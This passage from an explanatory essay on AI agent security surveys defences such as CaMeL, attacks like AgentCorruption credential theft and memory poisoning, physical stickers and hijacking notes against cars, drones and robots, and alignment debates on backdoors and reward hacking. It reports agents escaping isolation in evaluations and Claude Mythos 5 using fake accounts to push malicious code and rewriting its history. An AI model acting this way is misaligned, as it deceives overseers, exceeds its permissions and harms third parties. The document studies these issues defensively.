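Ordinary software then runs the program line by line. For lines 2 and 3 it calls a second model, the reader, which reads the notes but has no tools. The reader can only fill in the value the program needs, such as an email address. If someone has hidden a command in the notes, the reader may return a wrong address, but it can't add a step to the program. The software doesn't pass the reader's output to the planner, so the command can't reach the planner that way.

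In 2023, Willison had proposed splitting the work between two models. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that this protects the plan but not the data it uses. An attacker who changes Bob's address in the notes will receive the document, even though the assistant follows the user's plan exactly.

CaMeL therefore attaches labels to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The address gets a label showing that it came from the notes, and the document gets a list of the people who can already open it. When the program combines two values, the result may go only to people who are on both lists:

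readers(a combined with b) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

If Ana and Bob may read one report, and Bob and Chen may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy, which is also ordinary code. A policy for email might allow a message if the user typed the address or if the recipient is already allowed to read everything in the message. Otherwise the software stops and asks the user. In the example, the results depend on the notes as follows:

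| What the notes contain | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Bob's address and the name of a document he can open | The software sends it |
| A hidden command to delete the user's calendar | Nothing is deleted, because the program has no such step |
| A stranger's address in place of Bob's | The software stops, because the stranger can't open the document |
| The name of a different document that Bob can also open | The software sends the wrong document |
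| Bob's address, but he works elsewhere and can't open the document | The software stops and asks the user, although nothing is wrong |

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive.

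In return, the developer gets a guarantee that training can't offer, one that doesn't depend on how cleverly an attacker words an injection. But the guarantee covers only what the policies specify, and it holds only if the software enforcing them has no bugs. Information can also leak indirectly. If a program contacts an outside website once for every unpaid bill in a private file, the site's owner can learn the number of unpaid bills by counting the visits.

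Some tasks don't fit the design. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email says, the plan depends on text that the planner isn't allowed to read. The labels can also be too restrictive. Combining values can only shorten the list of permitted readers, so after a long task that draws on many files, the assistant may have a report it can't send to anyone without asking.

### Later designs

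CaMeL works best when its planner can predict what the tools will return. The planner usually can't do this for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because each click leads to a new page. In January 2026, Hanna Foerster and colleagues adapted the approach to such agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Their planner writes a complete plan before the agent sees the screen, with branches for what might appear, such as whether a site requires a login. Because the plan is already complete, text on a web page can't add a branch to it.

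This restriction reduces performance much more than CaMeL did in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker can also misdirect the agent without injecting any instructions, by changing what appears on the page, such as its buttons, so that the agent follows a branch the planner wrote for a different situation. Foerster and colleagues called this branch steering and concluded that a fixed plan needs further protection.

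That May, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argued for a more general version of the approach, with developers treating the model as an untrusted component. Operating systems already treat programs this way, checking each request to open a file whatever the program's purpose. For agents, a separate checker would examine every action before it happens, and nothing the agent reads could change the checker or widen the agent's permissions. The same limits would apply whether a bad action came from an attacker, a mistake or a flaw in the model's goals.

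The paper also tests these principles against eleven attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products. In all eleven, information reached a place it shouldn't have, and in at least six the agent had more access than it needed. In one, a hostile document planted an instruction in ChatGPT's saved memory, and the Mac app sent the user's later conversations to an attacker. According to the paper, outside material should never have been able to change a record of the user's preferences, and the app shouldn't have been able to contact arbitrary servers.

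This is good evidence that attackers exploit familiar weaknesses, but it's easier to identify the missing rule after an attack than to write it beforehand. The position paper doesn't measure how many attacks such a system would stop or how much useful work it would prevent. It describes the hardest parts as open problems, including how to track information from different sources once a model has mixed it together. CaMeL avoids some of this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the planner, but a developer who wants one model to read everything can't do that.

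### What the limits leave open

The fourth row of the CaMeL table shows an attack that can succeed without breaking any rules. An attacker who can edit the notes can give a false document name, and one who writes an email can lie about a deadline. If the user asks for a summary, the reader may leave out something important, and even an accurate summary of a false document would mislead the user. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't try to prevent this, since their system controls actions and data but doesn't check whether a document is true.

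Someone also has to write the policies. An Android app usually has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent may book a flight and then reorganise a company's files, and each job needs different access. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore suggests generating a policy from the user's request and proving mathematically that it enforces the intended limits. But the request is in everyday language, so the policy may not be what the user meant, even if software enforces it perfectly.

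Companies have begun to automate part of the checking. EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* reported in December 2026 that AWS Greenlight uses automated reasoning, methods based on formal logic, to examine what agents can reach. This may find a permission that breaks a company's written rule, but it doesn't determine what the rule should be.

Harm can also come from a series of actions that are each allowed. An agent's job may include reading a salary file and emailing a supplier, but not emailing the salaries to the supplier. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorted 116 papers by the part of the agent they concern and how long the attack takes to unfold. Seven of the 28 categories had no published defence, and researchers had documented attacks in three of those seven. None of the tests in the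 survey measured attacks that build up over several sessions. This gap matters because a checker that considers each action separately can miss an attack spread over several weeks. The exact counts are uncertain, because one person did all the sorting and the survey left out most industry reports.

When the rules don't settle whether to allow an action, most designs ask the user. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 50 times a day and an attacker is behind one request in 1,000. The user meets a hostile request about once every 20 days, after approving hundreds of harmless ones. By then, few people are likely to be reading closely. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Amazon's top security engineer has said human review in general breaks down under repetition. Asking less often would help, but the rules would then have to settle more cases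 without the user.

The software that enforces these limits can also fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations used shared infrastructure to get around their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The enforcing software and everything else the agent can reach must therefore withstand a hostile program.

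### One agent's access to all the others

On 8 October 2026 Zenity published AgentCorruption, an attack on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents. Cornelißen (2026) gives the fullest account of Zenity's report, in *AgentCorruption*. AgentCore runs each agent in its own small virtual machine, which should keep agents apart. But the machine also contains a service that gives the agent temporary credentials with the permissions of its "execution role".

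The researchers built a simple agent with a standard tool for making web requests. In an ordinary chat, they asked it to fetch its own credentials and send them to their server, and it did. The credentials also worked outside AWS's platform, so the researchers no longer needed the agent.

The role determined what they could do next. The default role covered all AgentCore resources in the same account and region. With it, the researchers could list the other agents, download their code, call internal agents not meant to be public, read users' private conversations, and retrieve stored keys for other services. They also wrote false entries into other agents' long-term memory, instructing those agents to consult a page under the attacker's control before every answer. The false entries remained after the stolen credentials expired, which happened within hours.

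Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) found no reports of anyone using the attack against real customers. The chat message was the only new part of the attack. Cornelißen points out that cloud security teams have known for years how stolen credentials and an overly broad role lead to a wider breach.

AWS had received similar warnings from two companies. Unit 42 told AWS in November 2025 that its starter toolkit for AgentCore created roles with access to every other agent's memory and code. An attacker could download another agent's code, find its memory identifier there, and use it to read or alter that agent's conversations. AWS told the researchers that these roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. Unit 42 published its findings the following April, according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*.

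Zenity first reported the access to credentials on 25 December 2025 and the broad default role on 12 January. According to Cornelißen's summary of Zenity's timeline, AWS made the credentials harder to obtain in February but left the role unchanged, and in April it closed the first report as "informative". Zenity found the same permissions still in place on 22 June. On 29 September, it found that AWS had removed the permissions to call other agents, read their private conversations and retrieve stored secrets.

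AWS doesn't accept that this was a vulnerability, and a spokesperson called it "expected and documented behavior". *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* (Eswar, 2026) adds that AWS's documentation warned that any code inside the virtual machine could obtain the credentials. AWS also stressed that access to another customer's account requires explicit permission, and recommended least privilege.

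Both security companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Zenity (2025) had announced a product for protecting AgentCore agents three weeks before its first report to AWS. But AWS also told Unit 42 that the toolkit's roles didn't follow least privilege, so the two sides agree on the main fact and disagree about who should have narrowed the permissions. AWS is right that customers could write their own roles, but agents belonging to customers who don't will run with the default permissions, even if the documentation warns against them.

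The February change made the attack harder, but roles still need to be narrow. New agents must now request a session token before they can get credentials. This blocks many simple web tools, but an agent that can run commands may still be able to make the request. Eswar reports that AWS advises giving an agent's role no more privileges than the users who call it have. That would remove the confused deputy problem, because a stranger who took over a public chatbot would gain only the access that any member of the public already had.

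## Attacks on vehicles, drones and robots

The 2014 Jeep Cherokee had a weakness much like AgentCore's broad default permissions. Its radio was connected to both of the car's internal networks, which link the small computers that run the brakes, steering, engine and locks. Someone who took over the radio might be able to send commands to all of those computers. The 2015 warning, read most literally, is about this kind of event, in which an outsider takes control of a machine that software operates.

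### The Jeep

In July 2015 Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek, of the security firm IOActive, hacked into a Jeep from miles away while a *Wired* reporter was driving it on a highway (Fortune, 2015). They got in through the radio, which accepted connections over the mobile phone network. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes how they then reprogrammed a second chip, which could send messages to the rest of the car.

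Simple rules in the other computers limited what Valasek and Miller could do. Most of these computers ignore mechanics' test commands when the car is travelling faster than 5 to 10 miles an hour, so the pair could disable the brakes or take full control of the steering only at low speed. They also tried sending false braking messages alongside the genuine ones. In their earlier research, a Toyota Prius had acted on whichever messages arrived more often, but the Jeep's brake computer detected the conflict and switched off collision prevention.

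Because the Jeep could park itself, its steering accepted commands from the network, and Valasek and Miller sent it their own. The attack didn't involve any learned behavior, and they had no need to deceive the system that detected lane markings and corrected the steering.

Repair was slow but nearly complete. Valasek and Miller first told Fiat Chrysler about the vulnerable radio in October 2014, and the company released a patch on 16 July 2015, five days before *Wired* published its article. The mobile network Sprint then blocked the connection Valasek and Miller had used, and Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, shows that the company had repaired about 75% of them by April 2016 and 98.6% by July 2017. Some owners didn't have to do anything, because the company updated their radios remotely.

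### Stickers on a stop sign

An attacker who can't get into a car's software can try to change what its camera sees. The faint alterations to a digital image that fool a classifier are hard to use on a real object. A camera may not pick them up, a printer may not reproduce their colours, and the picture changes as the car approaches.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, dealt with this by searching for one pattern that worked across many photographs of a sign, taken from different distances and angles. They limited the pattern to printable colours and a few patches that looked like graffiti, then put the resulting black and white stickers on a real stop sign.

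Their classifier read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in every test photograph, taken from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. When they filmed the sign with a phone while driving towards it at up to 20 miles an hour, the classifier made the same mistake in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. A second classifier, tested on its own version of the stickered sign, misread it in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the frames.

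These conditions greatly helped the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers, neither of which was driving the car, and knew all their parameters. They also cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. When the cropping was partly random instead, the stickers produced the intended label about 70% of the time on one classifier and 60% on the other.

A real car also has to find the sign in the scene, using a separate type of model called a detector. A 2017 reply to an early version of the work was titled *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Eykholt and colleagues later reported that an improved version of their method fooled a detector.

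### Cars and drones on sale

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign recogniser, using altered speed limit signs in real driving conditions. In March 2019, the Chinese security team Tencent Keen Security Lab showed in *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) that stickers on the road could lead a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, into the lane for oncoming traffic. Three stickers were enough, according to CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot*.

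The same team had also broken into Autopilot's software and steered a Tesla with a wireless gamepad. Tesla had fixed the main software flaw with security updates in 2017 and 2018, but it announced no fix for the stickers. It called them "not a real-world concern", saying a driver can always take over with the steering wheel or brakes. That answer only works for a car with an attentive driver.

Neither 2019 test shows how many cars such attacks would work on. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, measured this on four recent car models from leading brands in the US. They recreated three published attacks, including Eykholt and colleagues', and used each to design stickers for stop signs and 25 mph signs. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using two publicly available AI models and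 hoped the stickers would also work on the cars.

Only two of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack stopped the car from showing the sign to its driver. In the original papers, the average success rate for this kind of transfer was 51.6%. Both successful attacks were against the stop sign on the same car and worked in all three runs, and one used Eykholt and colleagues' method. Wang and colleagues tested only in sunshine on a rooftop car park, at 5 miles an hour.

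They suggested that the cars' memory was one reason for the low rate. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second and kept it in memory until they had passed its location, even if the sign had been gone for a minute. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car therefore has to succeed every time the car could recognise it. If the car has ten independent chances and the stickers work 90% of the time on each, they hide the sign for the whole approach only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there. With the same ten chances, a fake sign that the car accepts 10% of the time on each would fool it at least once in about 65% of approaches.

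The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't explain the results for these four cars very well. The car without such a memory resisted every attack, and the one car the stickers fooled had one. A simpler explanation is that the stickers didn't suit the cars' models. An attacker who bought one of the cars and experimented on it might do much better.

Consumer drones did worse. Some can follow their owner by keeping a box around the person in the camera image. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an umbrella with a printed pattern that makes the tracking software shrink this box to a small part of the umbrella, so the drone flies closer. It fooled all three commercial drones tested. Two crashed, and the researchers caught the third with a net gun once it was close enough. The attack on the learned tracking software was enough to bring down the whole drone.

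### Machines that take orders in words

Robots increasingly use a language model as a planner. The model takes a request, often with camera images, and outputs a plan or commands that other software turns into movement. A jailbreak can therefore lead to harmful actions as well as harmful text.

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues automated the search for such jailbreaks. One model wrote requests, a second checked whether the robot's model had accepted a harmful task, and a third checked whether the robot could carry out the commands in the answer. They tried this on a self-driving model from NVIDIA, a wheeled research robot that used GPT-4o, and the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog that takes spoken requests. The search often succeeded on every task they set. The self-driving test involved no moving car, because the model only wrote plans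 for seven short video clips.

These attacks require someone to be able to talk to the robot, whereas a printed sign only has to be in front of its camera. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) had a language model suggest short phrases for a sign, tested them on many pictures, and then searched for the colours that worked best. They assumed that the attacker knew the machine's task and standing instructions and could send test queries to the same model, but had no access to its internals. The table shows how often each model made the attacker's intended decision on pictures not used in the search.

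| Task | Type of test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A drone chooses a roof to land on | Simulated city | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| A car chooses its next move | Street photographs with the sign added digitally | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| A drone looks for a police car | Simulated city | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
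| A small robot car faces an obstacle | Printed sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| The same robot car | Printed sign beside the obstacle | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, made the wrong decision fairly often even without a sign, so the attack's success rate overstates the sign's effect. GPT-4o was better at the tasks and easier to redirect, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its skill at reading text. In one test with the robot car, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the risk of a collision but concluded that it was safe to go ahead because the sign indicated it was.

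In the landing task, signs in plain, high-contrast colours diverted GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, compared with 72.8% when the search chose the colours too. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked in the driving task, so people nearby might not understand the instructions on a sign meant for a car.

Simpler notes have worked less often. For *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026), Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues wrote 20 notes by hand and placed each one on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. GPT-4o followed the note in 27.0% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, but notes presented as coming from an operator or a safety system worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on the wording of the robot's task.

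More detailed instructions made the robot easier to hijack. When the researchers told Gemini only to put a fruit in the blue basket, the notes succeeded 21.3% of the time. When they explained the whole sorting rule, the rate rose to 41.2%, partly because a note could now be worded as a change to the rule. Qwen's rate may have been low because it missed the notes, since its explanations usually didn't mention them. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that a more noticeable sign might hijack it more often.

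Such experiments can seem more realistic than they are. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the fruit-sorting study as a test on a real robot. The table, notes and arm were real, but the models saw only photographs and the arm never carried out a plan. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) included physical tests, but the success rates of 70% to 98% it reports come from simulations. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a study of robot teams, the researchers put the text of a notice straight into the model's input. They describe their success rates as an upper bound because a real camera would misread some of the words.

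Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 96 papers on robots run by large AI models and found no shared benchmark, so these rates can't be used to rank the machines. The models in Burbano's and Samarakoon's studies are also well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

### What an attacker needs, and what repair takes

| Route | What the attacker needs | Most realistic test | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
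| Ordinary software | A network connection and a flaw in the code | A Jeep on a public highway | A patch that closes the flaw |
| Altered scene | A sticker or printed pattern that suits the machine's model | Cars and drones on sale | Retraining, or checks that don't depend on one picture |
| Words | A sentence, spoken or on a sign | A commercial robot dog, and a small robot car | Screening the text, a second check of the plan, or fixed limits on movement |

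Attacking through software takes the most skill but reaches the furthest. Valasek and Miller could have attacked vulnerable cars anywhere in the United States, while a sticker affects only the machines that pass it. An attack that uses a written sentence takes the least preparation, especially if the attacker can reuse one that someone else has found to work.

Ordinary software is the easiest to repair. After Fiat Chrysler's patch, the Jeep no longer accepted incoming connections, and its owner lost nothing of value. No equivalent change exists for a camera, because a car needs images of the road. Earlier experiments showed that retraining a classifier on altered pictures helps but somewhat reduces its accuracy.

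Robots that read text face the same difficulty. Samarakoon and colleagues stopped every attack by covering all text in the image before it reached the model. Warning the model to ignore written instructions was less reliable, reducing the attack success rate to 0.3% for Gemini but only to 6.7% for GPT-4o. They did not test notes designed to get around these defences. Covering text also prevents a robot from doing jobs such as reading medicine labels. Burbano and colleagues point out that a self-driving car can't be limited to instructions from known people, because it may have to obey a sign held up by an unfamiliar road worker.

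The Jeep's low-speed rule suggests a better approach, since it limited the damage no matter who sent the commands. A robot's maker could similarly cap an arm's speed and reach near people, in software that the language model can't change. This wouldn't stop a note from making the robot put fruit in the wrong basket, but it could prevent an injury.

Robots with language models still have the older weaknesses, so an intruder may not need to deceive the AI. Gong and colleagues describe a study that found robots connected to the internet without any password, which let strangers read their sensors or send them control messages. In another study, an attacker positioned between a robot vacuum cleaner and the online model that guided it could replace the model's safe answers with unsafe movements.

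### The evidence on real attacks

Researchers staged all the attacks described above. In July 2015 Fiat Chrysler said that there had not been "a single real world incident" of an unauthorised remote hack of its vehicles, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*. In 2019 Tesla told Tencent Keen Security Lab that it had never seen a customer affected by anything in the team's research.

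Both companies had an interest in reassuring customers, and their statements don't cover later years, other manufacturers or robots that run on language models. The statements are also stronger evidence about break-ins than about stickers, because a break-in may leave traces in a car's software or a phone company's records. If stickers that looked like graffiti made a car miss a stop sign, an investigator could easily attribute the mistake to an ordinary recognition error.

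## Are attacks and alignment failures the same problem?

A sticker that makes a car miss a stop sign exploits a weakness that could also cause an accident without an attacker. In 2016 Paul Christiano, who later helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, applied a similar idea to AI in general. He wrote on a forum for alignment researchers that security problems and control problems are "basically the same". By control he meant getting an AI to do what its operators want, which researchers now usually call alignment.

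*Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, a post on LessWrong, quotes his two reasons. The first is that an AI that works in the real world needs code, hardware and rewards that stay stable when adversaries interfere. The second is that any hard failure that might arise naturally in an advanced AI "will likely first be engineered by an adversary". For example, a payments assistant might approve any invoice containing a certain odd combination of phrases. An honest supplier might write that combination once in ten years, but a fraudster who discovers it will use it the same day.

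These reasons support a weaker claim than the one Christiano made. If adversaries can take over a system, its good behaviour won't last, so alignment requires security. And if attackers are more likely than accidents to expose weaknesses, many failures will probably first appear as attacks. Attacks and alignment failures could still have different causes and need different remedies.

### The replies to Christiano

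Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, hoped the two problems weren't so alike, because if they were, a safe AI would have to withstand every kind of hostile input. Christiano answered that it would only have to withstand opponents no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power. A much stronger opponent could always get in some other way, such as by breaking the system's physical security.

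Dai knew of two ways to secure a computer system: prove that it is secure, or find its weaknesses before an attacker does. A proof would need a formal definition of "no smarter than the best AI", which seemed very hard to write. And defenders can't expect to find every weakness that a smarter attacker would find.

Christiano thought adversarial training was the only promising approach. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, would look for situations in which the AI would do something catastrophic, and developers would add these to its training until the team found no more. Dai replied that an AI with different abilities might find weaknesses the red team had missed. A person also has to decide which outcomes count as catastrophic, and the red team won't learn to look for disasters that this person can't recognise.

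Later experiments on language models support Dai. Nasr and colleagues broke defences that relied on training against known attacks. They only had to search for attacks again after the defence was finished, and did not need to be smarter than the defenders.

Christiano hoped to make bad inputs harder to find by repeating a small improvement many times. He compared this with making a system more reliable. If a system answers a question correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority answer of three copies is right 97.2% of the time. Taking the majority of three such majorities raises this to 99.8%. But an input that always fools the system will fool every copy, so voting doesn't help against an attacker who finds one. Christiano had a different procedure in mind for such inputs, and admitted that it would never fix vulnerabilities that come from the learning process.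 If Ilyas and colleagues are right that networks learn fragile patterns because those patterns are useful, many adversarial examples exploit vulnerabilities of this kind.

One participant also worried that a focus on security would distract from problems with no close security equivalent, such as working out in detail what people value. Christiano thought a gap between an AI's values and people's would most likely cause trouble in a situation someone had designed to exploit it, but he agreed that this wasn't much like the security problems of the time.

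### A failure that waits for a password

Another commenter agreed that many control problems would show up first as security problems, but doubted that this was a general rule, because the AI may be in a position that outsiders don't share. For example, it might fail only when its input contains a secret password. An outsider would have trouble guessing the password, and the commenter thought it would be hard to engineer an attack that feeds an AI data to make it fail when it later sees a password.

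Gu and colleagues carried out such an attack the following year on a network that read traffic signs, using a yellow sticker as the trigger. Since then, researchers have planted triggers in language models with as few as 250 documents, and some planted behaviour has survived safety training.

The commenter also imagined triggers that no outsider could compute. For example, an AI could behave well until it saw two files with the same short code from a good hash function. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair. The commenter saw no realistic attack here either. But in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed how a dishonest trainer could build a trigger from a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody could detect this backdoor just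 by querying the model.

The commenter was therefore wrong about what attackers can build, but right that outsiders would struggle to find a password they hadn't chosen. If a hidden trigger arose by accident during training, an attacker probably wouldn't discover it first. Christiano's prediction is more accurate for types of failure than for individual failures. Planted backdoors let researchers study hidden triggers before anyone had found a natural one, but they don't show whether a particular model has a hidden trigger.

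Christiano expected outsiders to try manipulating an AI's human overseers before the AI itself did. Finally, the commenter worried that there might be no such warning if one system suddenly became far more capable than everything around it.

### What an attack can measure

Carlini's *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* gives alignment researchers a reason to study attacks even if they don't expect any attackers. An adversary's search for the worst thing a model can do gives an estimate of how bad an accident could be. If someone tries to make a model deceive its users and fails, the model is unlikely to deceive them by chance.

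This argument depends on how capable the adversary is. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety if the search was poor, or if the failure is triggered by a password the attacker doesn't know. A successful attack also doesn't show that an accident is likely. Suppose one input in a trillion makes a model misbehave. A billion ordinary messages have about a 0.1% chance of including such an input, but an attacker with a good search method might find one in an afternoon.

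Carlini also advised alignment researchers to avoid goals that require solving adversarial examples, since researchers had written more than nine thousand papers on the problem in ten years and made very limited progress. If a goal does require it, he said, "you're going to lose". One such goal is a model that never gives bomb instructions, whatever anyone types. Limiting which files an agent can open doesn't require solving adversarial examples, because the limit doesn't depend on how the model reacts to its input.

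Most alignment plans already ignore this advice, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, which FAR.AI published in March 2023. These plans use one AI system to train or check another. In training from human feedback, for instance, the chat model learns to write answers that get the highest possible score from the reward model.

Training a chat model against a reward model is a search for answers that raise a score, much as an attacker searches for a change to an image that raises a classifier's loss. If the reward model gives good answers a score of 5 and some strange, worthless answer a 9, training will push the chat model towards the worthless one. That answer is an adversarial example for the reward model, even though nobody intended it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

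FAR.AI rated the danger high when the helper's score directly trains the main system, as in training from human feedback and in schemes where AI systems debate before a judge. It rated the danger lower when the main system only imitates human examples, because a strange answer gets no extra reward, but such a system also stops improving at about the human level. It also rated tools that only inspect a finished system as safer. But if developers keep changing a model until it passes inspection, they are still selecting for models that fool the tools.

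One reader replied that human feedback could correct these errors. If the chat model finds an answer that the reward model overrates, people will see the answer, mark it down and retrain the reward model. A reward model that learns quickly from such corrections may not need to be robust in advance. FAR.AI had already considered this approach and thought it could fail if the chat model found new flaws faster than people could correct them, or learned answers that fooled people too.

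FAR.AI put the chance of solving adversarial robustness before AI transforms society at 20%, afterwards at 45%, and never at 35%. These are personal estimates. FAR.AI counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller attacks still worked. Given these odds, it was most interested in alignment methods that still work when someone or something fools the helper.

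### Whether training is an opponent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, urged alignment researchers to adopt the "security mindset", the habit of assuming that an intelligent opponent will look for any flaw. In 2023 Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, replied that the comparison with security was misleading because training a model to have good values usually involves no such opponent.

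If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will soon switch to the ones that get through, and the product will block almost none. But if an alignment technique gives a model good values 99% of the time, gradient descent won't adapt to defeat it. Pope considered such a technique very close to a full solution, although if it were used to train 100 models and failures were independent, there would be a 63% chance of at least one turning out badly.

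Pope accepted that chatbots face opponents, but pointed out that these opponents are their users, and that ChatGPT doesn't try to jailbreak itself. Pope also argued that good values can't require perfect robustness, because anyone might behave badly after enough pain, hunger or exhaustion, and people don't conclude from this that everyone has bad values. Pope thought it more important whether a person or an AI tries to avoid situations that would break their values.

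He also doubted that researchers could learn as much from breaking alignment methods as they do from breaking codes. Everyone can see when a code has been broken, but researchers disagree about whether jailbreaking a chatbot reveals a deep flaw in its training.

Some of Pope's critics answered that training can produce an adversary even if the training process isn't one itself. One reader described training as a search for any program that scores well on the developer's data and loss. This reader believed that most choices of data and loss lead to a program with the wrong goals, which would mean developers have to check their choices as carefully as a security engineer would. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but the two disagreed about how easily training would produce one.

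Arbital's *AI safety mindset* makes a similar point with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises the number it receives through its reward channel. Its designer, Marcus Hutter, imagined that people would control the number and use it to train the agent. Someone with a security mindset would ask whether the agent could raise the number another way, such as by taking control of the channel.

*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* argues that AI differs from ordinary technology because making a system more useful may create a powerful adversary, which would then require new kinds of security. One reply in the discussion was that developers can try to avoid creating such an adversary, and if they succeed, they will never need that security.

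Reward hacking shows that gradient descent can exploit a flaw even though, as Pope rightly says, it doesn't plot against anyone. His remedy was to avoid rewarding bad actions, which he admitted isn't easy when the reward comes from a learned model whose exact shape its makers don't know. How much the comparison with security helps therefore depends partly on how often developers unknowingly reward the wrong behaviour and how far the resulting damage spreads.

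### Small causes with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to coding requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, writing, for example, that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a small set of questions chosen to reveal the effect, while the original model almost never did.

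The insecure code alone doesn't explain the change. Betley and colleagues trained another copy on the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer-security class. This copy didn't become broadly misaligned. The first copy had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant would secretly give people bad code. In a further version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger was present, and the model showed the broader misbehaviour only with the trigger.

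An attacker could use this effect by slipping bad code into a company's training data. The company could also cause it by accident if it collected the same code from a public website without checking it. The training examples, the gradients and the resulting model would be identical in both cases. The first is a security problem and the second is an alignment problem, but a developer who has only the model may be unable to tell which one occurred.

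Reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour in a similar way. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that had read about ways to cheat on programming tests learned to use them during reinforcement learning. It also became more deceptive in other situations and sometimes sabotaged AI safety research. When instructions during training presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. As with the security class, what the cheating meant in context seems to have mattered more than the cheating itself.

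These studies support Christiano's view better than his original reasons did, because they concern causes, not just the order in which problems appear. In both kinds of failure, a model can generalise from a few examples in a way nobody wanted. But the studies don't show that all attacks work like this. The Jeep hackers exploited an open network connection, and better-aligned software would not have stopped them.

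### An attack without an outside attacker

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The Institute then reviewed 122 runs of one challenge and found that in 10 of them an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The Institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic counted nine Mythos 5 runs with such actions, out of 43.

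In one case, Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). When someone challenged the code, the model used a fake account to vouch for itself and rewrote the history of its changes. It also complained to the project's maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". The maintainer didn't accept the code, and the Institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

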